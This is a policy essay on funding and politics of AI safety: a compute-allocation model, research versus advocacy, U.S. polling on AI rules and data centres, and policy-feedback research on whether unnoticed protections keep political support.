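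Money can also arrive faster than people can use it. A ten-person research group that triples its budget in a year has to recruit twenty people, and its experienced researchers will spend much of that year interviewing and training them. If a group can use only $6 million of a $10 million grant well in the first year, the donor could hold back the rest or look for another group to fund. Small grants avoid this problem but create more paperwork, since twenty projects need twenty applications, contracts and reports. The British institute will face the same hiring problem if its budget rises by two-thirds, because it competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests.

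### Money from the industry

Some of the largest funders of AI safety depend on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, has more to give when the company's value rises. Its grants can pay for good research, but a researcher who depends on them might hesitate, even without being asked, to argue for a rule that would reduce the company's value. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is another source of money, but with so few large donors, the field is also vulnerable if any of them changes its mind.

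Public bodies can become dependent on AI companies too. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. The figure probably overstates the cost to the companies, since serving a model usually costs less than its list price. The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' models, and its scientists may build their tools around them. If they do, the government will have to pay the companies or rebuild the tools when the credits run out.

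This matters less for a laboratory that looks for dangerous diseases than it would for one that judges AI companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a more delicate position because it tests unreleased models with their developers' permission, and it presents this access as one of its main advantages. A developer that disliked its findings could give it less time or fewer models. Public funding protects the institute's salaries, but only a legal right of access would remove the developers' leverage over its tests.

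### Taking computing power from customers or research

The companies' largest safety decisions concern computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI more capable than humans. Because the pledged amount is fixed, its share of the total shrinks as a company adds computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, a 20% share falls to 1.25% in two years. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, but the company also uses its chips for work other than research.

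If a regulator wanted a larger share of compute to go to safety, a developer could take it from serving customers or from research that makes its models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options using a mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and takes responsibility for the results.

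The model covers one developer's progress from an automated programmer to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The developer's total computing power doubles every six months. Progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so halving that share cuts the pace to 71% of full speed at any given moment. The cut delays the finish by only about four months, because the developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

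In each month, the danger of losing control of AI is

[*h* + *k* × (speed of progress)] × exp(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of spending a month at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger of advancing to a higher level, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves all later danger. Going slowly adds months of exposure to *h*, but also gives *S* more time to grow before capability reaches more dangerous levels.

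Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(*s*/0.05),

where *s* is the share of computing power spent on safety. The first half represents what the developer learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying how people use its products. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator in the model minimises the chance of catastrophe without delaying any stage by more than 12 months or reducing customers' service by more than a set amount. In the main case, that amount is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra computing power for safety comes from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45% to about 35%, and the safety share rises to nearly 15%. Customers lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of its value, because in the model the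 last units are worth less to them than the first. Safety knowledge then grows about 36% faster.

From this starting point, taking another unit of computing power from capability research reduces danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to build up. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research ends. If all those chips can serve customers immediately, it is better to take computing power from customers, which reduces danger by 0.084 for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for capability research. If none of them can, customers lose less from the delay and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, so research should give up computing power too. The two sources are equally good when customers would receive 63.5% of all computing power after capability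 research ends.

This answer is fragile. If the regulator allows customers to lose 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5%, capability research becomes the better source of computing power whatever happens afterwards, because customers have so little left that each further cut hurts them more. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went on something other than paying customers. If all of that were capability research, research would be the better source, but some of it must be safety work and other uses. Gan estimates elsewhere that paying customers account for at most 27% to 38%, and at 38% the remainder is 62%, just below the threshold.

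Safety research should come early, because knowledge gained in the first month reduces danger in every later month. If it starts early and customers pay, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%. Starting from 25% instead, the same policy lowers the risk to 14%. In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts, which many people who worry about losing control of AI would find hard to accept. He further assumes that a regulator can see how one developer uses its chips and enforce the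 split. In practice, a company could relabel work on making its models more obedient as safety research, even if the work mainly made them easier to sell.

The model doesn't help divide effort between frontier developers and everyday uses, because the only harm it includes is loss of control. Customers appear in it as people who lose service. If the chips are fully redeployed, this makes the policy that does best in the model politically awkward, because users would notice slower or more expensive AI right away but couldn't see that a catastrophe had become less likely.

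### Research or advocacy

Funders also disagree about whether to pay for research or for advocacy that persuades officials to use what is already known. Advocacy here means informing and lobbying officials and the public, not election spending. American tax law limits how much charities may lobby and restricts private foundations further, so some donors cannot choose freely between research and advocacy.

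The case for advocacy begins with incentives. A developer that releases a model early keeps most of the profit, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Better research doesn't change this. Companies already know of many safety measures they don't use, and another paper recommending them would probably have little effect. Advocates add that delay does more harm when the technology is moving fast, and that even a law that will be out of date in five years can protect people until then.

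They also think funders judge advocacy by the wrong standard. Research funders look for something new because a study that repeats an earlier one may add little. But a legislator who hears the same warning from four independent people is more likely to act than one who hears it once. A donor who turns down an advocacy group because another group already talks to the same committee may therefore be rejecting the repetition that makes advocacy work.

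People who favour research answer that advocates can do damage. A clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or produce a bad law that is hard to replace, whereas a useless study mostly wastes money. Public alarm without a specific proposal could lead a government to try to build powerful AI before its rivals do. Some also expect hard evidence of dangerous behaviour by AI systems to persuade politicians more than any number of meetings would. Advocates doubt this, because people often explain away warnings they weren't already prepared to take seriously.

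Both sides can find support in the recent state laws. Another technical paper probably would not have saved New York's audit requirement, which was dropped during negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. But setting better standards for the Illinois audits, or a better threshold than 10²⁶ operations, would require research on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

This suggests that the better use of money depends on how close a law is to passing. For example, if a bill would prevent 100 units of harm and has a 20% chance of becoming law, a campaign that raised the chance to 30% would prevent 10 more units on average. Research that improved the bill so that it would prevent 130 units would add only 6 on average, because the bill would probably fail anyway. If the bill already had a 60% chance, the same research would add 18, while a campaign that raised the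 chance by ten points would still add 10.

The risk of backfire can reverse the first result. If there is a one-in-three chance that the campaign lowers the odds from 20% to 10% instead of raising them, its average benefit falls to about 3 units, half that of the research. Much of the dispute is about that probability and whether there will be time to try again. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years see little value in waiting for a better bill that would arrive too late, while those who expect it to take decades worry more about locking in a poor one.

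Both camps also have an interest in the answer, since many people who call for more advocacy run advocacy organisations and many who call for more research are researchers. A funder could learn more by tracking particular bills and recording whether they failed for lack of votes or because nobody knew how to write a workable rule.

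## What people want from AI rules and what they notice

Large majorities of Americans, including most voters in both parties, want stricter rules for AI. But they rank AI far behind the cost of living when pollsters ask them to compare issues. Much of the anger that reached the ballot in November 2026 was about data centres, which neither audits of frontier AI nor rules for chatbots would affect.

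### Support for stricter rules

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

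Polls that asked different questions about AI regulation got similar answers. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive project Navigator Research, reports an early October poll in which 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation in a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters that ended on 5 October. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

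These questions are easy to agree with. Few people will choose innovation over the public interest when a pollster offers only those two options. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but many respondents may not have considered it one. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that only 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. A harder question would be whether people would accept a higher price or a worse product in return for safety.

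Public support stays high when survey questions describe rules for frontier AI rather than everyday uses. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to making people choose. In June, it asked 1,007 likely voters to pick between policies for advanced AI, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, including no regulation and a ban. Preempting state AI laws did worst of all the proposals. The institute advocates AI regulation, so its wording deserves some caution, but neutral pollsters have also found strong support for mandatory standards.

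People also care who does the checking. When Navigator asked them to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. The Illinois audit seems to offer the independent review that the 48% want, but it holds developers to frameworks they wrote themselves. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Some supporters of independent review might therefore like the Illinois audit less once they knew that developers write the frameworks.

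### Catastrophe, jobs, bills, fraud and children

Many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. That share was roughly the same in August 2025, even though AI agents broke into several companies between the two polls. The breaches may have made existing worries feel more urgent without making many more people worried.

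Even more people worry about work. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, ahead of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs available in the United States, 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase.

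The gap between jobs and catastrophe disappears when pollsters ask about the government's priorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents in these polls could support both because they did not have to choose between them.

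Neither the frontier laws nor Adam's Law addresses job losses. A truck driver who wants AI regulation because he expects a self-driving truck to replace him would get nothing from either, even if the protection was highly visible to other people.

Power bills matter because data centres use so much electricity. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 65% of people in the same survey opposed an AI data centre in their community, and that 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. So a little under half of all adults opposed a local data centre and gave electricity costs as a reason. By September, opposition to a local data centre had risen to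 72%.

Fraud and harm to children are harder to compare with the other concerns. When Navigator asked people to choose their top two worries from a list, safety and security was the most common choice, at 44%, while effects on the economy and on society each got 35%. But the safety and security category combined scams with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% doesn't show how many people were worried about scams in particular.

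Navigator's only example about young people was students failing to develop skills, which it grouped with fake content and dependence on AI. A year and a half earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found broad concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation, but that result can't be compared with a 2026 figure for catastrophe. The near-unanimous votes for Adam's Law are better evidence of political support for protecting children than any of these polls.

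Quinnipiac's September poll included one direct comparison. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The frontier laws cover dangers of both kinds, including a terrorist using a frontier model to make a pathogen as well as loss of control, so the result doesn't show that the public prefers rules on everyday uses to frontier rules.

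### What workers would get in return

Demand for strict rules on workplace AI depends on who gains when workers lose their jobs. Researchers at four European and South Korean institutions surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Social Europe reports that majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

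The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, in three scenarios:

- Workers lose their jobs and the firm makes no extra profit.
- Workers lose their jobs and the firm's profits rise.
- Workers lose their jobs but new jobs appear as well.

Support for strict regulation was highest when nobody gained, lower when the firm made more money, and lowest when there were new jobs. When there were new jobs, the preferred level of regulation fell below "moderate" for everyone except people on the left, and it came close to doing so for them too. Left-wing respondents generally wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario mattered at least as much as ideology.

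Surprisingly, people did not want the strictest rules when profits rose. They should have if they mainly resented companies getting rich by replacing workers. Perhaps they expected some of the money to reach other people through wages or taxes, or thought that losing jobs for no gain was pointless.

Support for strict rules was higher in the United States and Britain than in Denmark and Norway. Social Europe suggests that generous unemployment insurance may explain part of this difference. If so, a legislature could meet some of the demand for AI regulation by improving unemployment insurance, which regulates neither frontier developers nor uses of AI.

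These effects may not be as large as they look. Social Europe's article leaves out how the researchers assigned the scenarios. If each person answered all three, they could compare the scenarios and adjust their answers, which might exaggerate the differences. The article gives two dates for the survey, spring 2024 and between 2024 and 2025. Both precede the breaches of 2026, so the survey can't show how people reacted to those breaches.

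### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of the frontier agenda argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

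Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. An advocate for a frontier law can therefore probably talk about extinction without weakening public concern about biased hiring or fake images.

Leicht's argument that advocates have limited political capital could still be right, because it concerns how officials use their time and influence. People can add one concern without giving up another, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. The experiments also measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines, whereas a real campaign lasts for months and competes for space in the news.

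### Agreement and salience

*Salience* is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from whether they agree with a policy. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 86,000 support a safety standard, but only 1% of them would change their vote over it. Another 9,000 oppose it, and 10% of them would change their vote. A legislator who repeals the standard would lose 860 votes and gain 900, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than nine to one.

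AI has quickly become a higher priority for Americans. Navigator asks them to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI, rising to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but behind inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%).

Ten of the 14 points came after August. In those weeks, investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack and the head of Anthropic called for slower development of frontier AI. But an election campaign was also under way, and candidates from both parties turned against data centres. Navigator's figures don't show how much each of these contributed, and Navigator counts someone who puts AI fifth the same as someone who puts it first.

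Other measures vary widely. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the architect of New York's frontier law, who had reason to hope AI would rank higher. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

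A few weeks later, NBC's exit poll appeared to show the opposite. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In September, about seven in ten had told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

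| Date in 2026 | What people had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Say which of 13 issues they cared about | AI came last | Gold |
| September | Choose between a candidate for guardrails and one for faster development | About 70% preferred guardrails | WSHU |
| October | Pick five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% included AI | Navigator Research |
| October | Name the country's most important issue | 3% named AI data centres | Reason |
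| November | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% said crucial or major | Free Press Journal |

These results are compatible. A voter can tell an exit pollster that prices, healthcare and data centres were all crucial, but can name only one as the most important. The guardrails question includes none of a candidate's other positions, so it shows which side of the issue is popular but not how many people would abandon their usual party over it. Questions that force people to rank issues are more informative for a legislator considering repealing a safety law.

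Reason's writer, who is sympathetic to data centres, argues that the 3% understates their importance to voters, because nobody would have named them in 2024 and some voters who put the cost of living first are angry about electricity prices. That is a fair point, but it suggests that these voters want cheaper electricity, which an audit of a frontier developer won't give them.

### Why a vote against data centres is not a vote for frontier rules

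News outlets disagree about the subject of the exit poll question. Free Press Journal refers to AI and data centres, Reason to AI data centres, and Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, to data centres alone. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters called the issue crucial and another 33% a major factor. If the question was only about data centres, the combined 56% doesn't directly measure opinion on AI safety.

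Even on the broadest wording, the answer doesn't show what voters wanted. Those who called data centres a major factor may have voted out of concern about higher bills, noise, water use, their jobs or losing control of AI. Some may have wanted the construction work, though probably few did, since 76% in the same exit poll opposed a new data centre in their community.

Local ballots show more clearly which remedies voters want. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and supporters of restrictions won nearly all of them. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and a requirement for voters to approve construction. None of these remedies involves testing a model or reporting an incident. If an Ohio town blocks a data centre, the developer can train the same model in another state.

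A legislature could therefore repeal its frontier law and still satisfy many of the voters in the 56% by freezing data centre construction in the same session. If it instead kept the law and let construction continue, voters worried about their bills would have no reason to be grateful.

Some evidence points to a wider distrust of AI that might help frontier rules. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see from the road, so they may attract anger about the rest of the industry. Campaigners could try to turn that anger into support for safety laws, but the exit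 poll doesn't show that this has happened.

### What nobody has asked

The worry that people see little benefit from frontier rules depends on what they know and what they would choose. None of the polls above makes people choose between rules for the largest developers and rules for all uses of AI. The AI Policy Institute's questions come closest, but they compare mandatory standards with alternatives such as a ban, so they measure how strict people want the rules to be, not how widely they want them to apply.

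A better survey could ask each person to divide 100 inspectors between a few frontier developers and the many organisations that use AI. Most people would need some background first. For everyday harms, a questionnaire from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) might serve as a model. It describes AI programs already in use that have given wrong information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups unfairly. The survey would also need an equally fair description of frontier risks, and should present the two descriptions in random order in case people favour whichever they read last.

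None of these polls test whether people know which AI rules protect them. Verasight's question about industry-drafted rules comes closest, but it measures suspicion of companies' motives, not knowledge of the law. Without that evidence, the claim that the public sees no benefit is a guess, though a plausible one, since few people read reports on a developer's website.

Such a test would have to allow for people who claim to know more than they do. A pollster could ask Californians whether they had heard of SB 53 and of an invented law with a similar name. If 40% said yes to the real law and 30% to the invented one, only about 14% would have heard of SB 53, assuming that 30% of those who hadn't said yes anyway.

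The two laws that show the contrast best can't be tested yet, because the Illinois audits and most of Adam's Law have not started. A pollster could survey parents in California and in a state without such a law before the chatbot duties begin in July 2027, and again a year later. The second survey should ask parents whether their children's chatbots have time limits and, if so, who they think is responsible for them. If most Californian parents credited the company, the law would have gained little support even from a protection they saw every day.

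## Whether protection that goes unnoticed loses political support

A law whose benefits people don't notice, or credit to somebody else, may have few defenders when its opponents try to repeal it. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades in welfare, disaster policy and regulation. Their work partly supports this worry, but some policies that people barely notice have lasted a long time, and some popular ones have not.

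### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depends on how widely its costs and benefits are spread. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), summarises Wilson's four types. The last column here adds possible examples from AI.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for the politics | Possible AI example |
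|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Audits of frontier developers |
| Many | A few | Client | A tax break for data centres |
| A few | A few | Interest group | A dispute between publishers and developers over training data |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | A rule for every employer that uses AI to hire |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit rule costs each of eight developers $10 million a year and is worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth nearly four times what it costs. But a developer could sensibly spend several million dollars a year lobbying against it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a benefit of $1 a year. Such a rule usually needs a political entrepreneur, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, to act for people who won't organise themselves.

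Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for students of political analysis, revises Wilson's scheme to sort policies by whether their supporters and opponents are organised, because politics partly determines how costs and benefits fall. An organised group, such as the National Rifle Association, knows its interests and can turn them into a practical programme, act together, and reward or punish politicians. Congress has repeatedly rejected stronger background checks at gun shows, although about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favour them. Future victims of gun violence are poorly organised, since they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of future victims of an AI catastrophe, and public support for AI safety standards, which polls put above 80%, may protect them no better.

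Cameron notes that politicians may still look after an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry later and hold them responsible. Voters could easily blame a legislator who repealed an audit requirement six months before a catastrophe. If the catastrophe came ten years later, few voters would remember the repeal, and the legislator might have retired.

DeLong also reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is common in AI. If developers pass the cost of an audit on to their customers, many people pay for it, but if the audit prevents the theft of a valuable model, the model's owner may gain the most.

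### Programmes that create their own defenders

*Policy feedback* is the way a policy, once in force, creates or fails to create supporters and opponents. When President Lyndon Johnson signed Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, he was counting on its beneficiaries to defend it. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) argued that such beneficiaries helped large social programmes survive the governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traced the same process in Social Security, the American state pension, which gave older people the money and free time to take part in politics and a shared reason to do so.

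Companies can defend a policy that voters don't notice. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argued that the deregulation of American airlines lasted partly because companies rebuilt their businesses around it. The Illinois audits could gain a small but organised group of defenders in a similar way. Audit firms will earn fees from the audits, and a developer that has already paid to comply may want its competitors to pay too.

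Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, warn against relying on feedback, describing a reform's power to change politics as "contingent, conditional, and contested". They examine the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, President Barack Obama's laws on health insurance and finance, and argue that political scientists had paid too little attention to how fragile established policies can be. Early research on feedback mostly concerned welfare programmes from a period when many Republicans accepted an active federal government. Supporters of a new AI law can't count on its opponents coming to accept it.

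### Benefits that people don't credit to government

Suzanne Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) explains how a policy can help people without winning their support. In a 2008 survey of about 1,400 Americans, 57% said they had never used a government social programme. The interviewers then went through a list of 21 such programmes, and 94% of that group had used at least one.

The error was most common where the government's role was hardest to see. Of the people who had claimed the mortgage interest deduction, 60% said they had never used a government programme, compared with about 40% of those on Medicare and 25% of those who had received food stamps. Mettler argues that when government provides benefits through the tax system or private companies, people don't recognise them as government benefits, and so don't form opinions about the policy or defend it. Adam's Law also works through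 private companies, which makes it more like the mortgage deduction than Medicare.

But the mortgage deduction is more than a century old, and Congress has limited it, most recently in 2017, without abolishing it. Estate agents and house builders know they benefit from it and lobby to keep it. Mettler's survey helps explain why the public doesn't defend a hidden policy, but such a policy may survive anyway if an organised group gains from it. Advocacy groups and perhaps some audit firms support frontier audits, but this is much less support than the housing industry gives the deduction.

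### Benefits for the poor and benefits for everyone

The best-known claim that targeting weakens a policy comes from research on welfare. *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (Korpi and Palme, 1998) points out that the budget for redistribution isn't fixed. Suppose one country spends 5% of its national income on benefits and gives 80% of the money to the poorest third, while another spends 15% and gives them 40%. The poor receive 4% of national income in the first country and 6% in the second, although the second targets them much less.

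Korpi and Palme compared income surveys from 11 rich democracies, mostly from the mid-1980s, and found that countries that aimed their benefits more narrowly at the poor reduced inequality less. Their explanation was that when benefits go only to the poor, better-off workers pay for programmes they don't use, so they side with the middle class against higher spending. When everybody receives benefits, workers and the middle class both want to protect them. They concluded that the more a country targets benefits at the poor, the less likely it is to reduce poverty and inequality.

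Eleven countries make a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides targeting. Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis in *Progress for the Poor* (2011) with the same countries and methods, and found that the relationship weakened over the 1990s and 2000s. A later test from the Institute for the Study of Labor in Bonn found a "very weak" link, according to *Benefits targeting ‘weakly linked’ to redistribution*. If anything, the countries that targeted more also redistributed more, especially when they spent a lot overall. Brady and Bostic extended the analysis to more countries and to public preferences for redistribution, and proposed a revised version of the paradox. Most recent studies do not find the original paradox.

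Even if the paradox held for welfare, it would apply poorly to AI safety. A welfare programme targets the people who receive the benefit, so middle-class taxpayers can see that the money goes to someone else, whereas a frontier law targets the companies that bear the burden and protects those taxpayers as much as anyone. The paradox is still a reason not to treat the budget as fixed. The earlier examples divided 100 units of effort between the frontier and everyday uses as though the split had no effect on next year's total.

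### Disaster relief and preparedness

Disaster policy is a closer comparison, because preparing for a flood also prevents losses that nobody will see. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the president's party's share of the vote in each county with federal disaster spending there over the previous three years, for the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. *Relief* spending helps people after a disaster, while *preparedness* spending pays for things like flood defences and emergency training. Their method allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings from one election to the next.

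| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion a year | $195 million a year |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | About 0.8 points more when relief rises from $1 to $10 per person | None that they could detect |
| Effect of $1 on later damage | None that they could detect | About $7 less over one four-year election cycle, and about $15 less in total |

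By this estimate, the president's party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. The $15 figure discounts future savings at 4% a year and assumes that flood defences and other preparations lose 6% of their value each year. It is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already chosen the best ones, although a return well below $15 could still justify the spending. Adding $1 per person to preparedness in 2000 would have cost about $291 million and, on these numbers, produced a net gain of about $4 billion.

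Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason. Voters were just as unresponsive to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause. They didn't respond to large projects either. Who received the money did matter. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, while collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, had no detectable effect.

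This complicates the argument about visibility, because people can see workers clearing their street. Voters may need to receive something themselves before it affects their vote. Healy and Malhotra couldn't measure news coverage, though. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it remains unclear whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid directly to them.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.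 The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

The two studies are compatible if people value prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, but in a real election some voters never find out. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report from the same research that state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes that prevention wins no votes has no reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it, and the belief seems correct.

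Survey respondents can easily support a hypothetical governor because they don't have to pay the taxes, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Since 1990, voters in general elections have approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures from legislatures. But there were only 11 disaster prevention measures, so one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%. The results show that prevention isn't unpopular, but they don't show that it helps politicians win elections.

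A disaster can make people care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were different, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it. According to a discussion in the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, corporate scandals can also turn vague public opinion into pressure for reform, though perhaps only briefly. The July breach of Hugging Face might do the same for AI, in which case supporters of frontier rules would need to act before attention fades.

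Prevention that people notice can also lose political support. In the late 1990s the federal government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The programme may have won votes for the Democrats, who created it. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democratic vote rose by 1.9 points more in those communities than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though they couldn't rule out other causes. Despite the programme's local support, the Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact later got credit for limiting the damage from that earthquake.

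### A share for every state

If people reward what they receive themselves, a legislature might protect a safety programme by giving everyone a share. Congress did something like this with anti-terrorism grants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the main grant programme for police, firefighters and emergency planners. The guarantees for states and territories took up about 40% of the money, regardless of where terrorists were likely to strike. In 2004 Wyoming received about $38 per resident and New York about $5.

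The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to distribute the money strictly by risk. In 2007 Congress kept the guarantee but halved it to 0.375%, with a gradual reduction to 0.35%. Critics see the guarantee as a way to win votes in the Senate, where Wyoming has as many seats as New York. Its defenders answer that every state needs some basic equipment and training, which costs more per person in a small state, and that terrorists can choose the places with the weakest defences. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is close to Powell's argument about attackers who pick their targets.

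The guarantee didn't protect the programme's budget, which fell from about $1.7 billion in 2004 to about $300 million in 2012. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk fell much less, from about $670 million to about $490 million. One reason is that Congress let the Department of Homeland Security divide a smaller total by risk in 2012. But the programme for cities had also expanded, from seven urban areas in 2003 to 64 in 2010, before the department cut the number to 31. Legislators clearly want a share for the people they represent, but there is less evidence that giving them one makes a programme last.

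### Stricter rules for fewer banks

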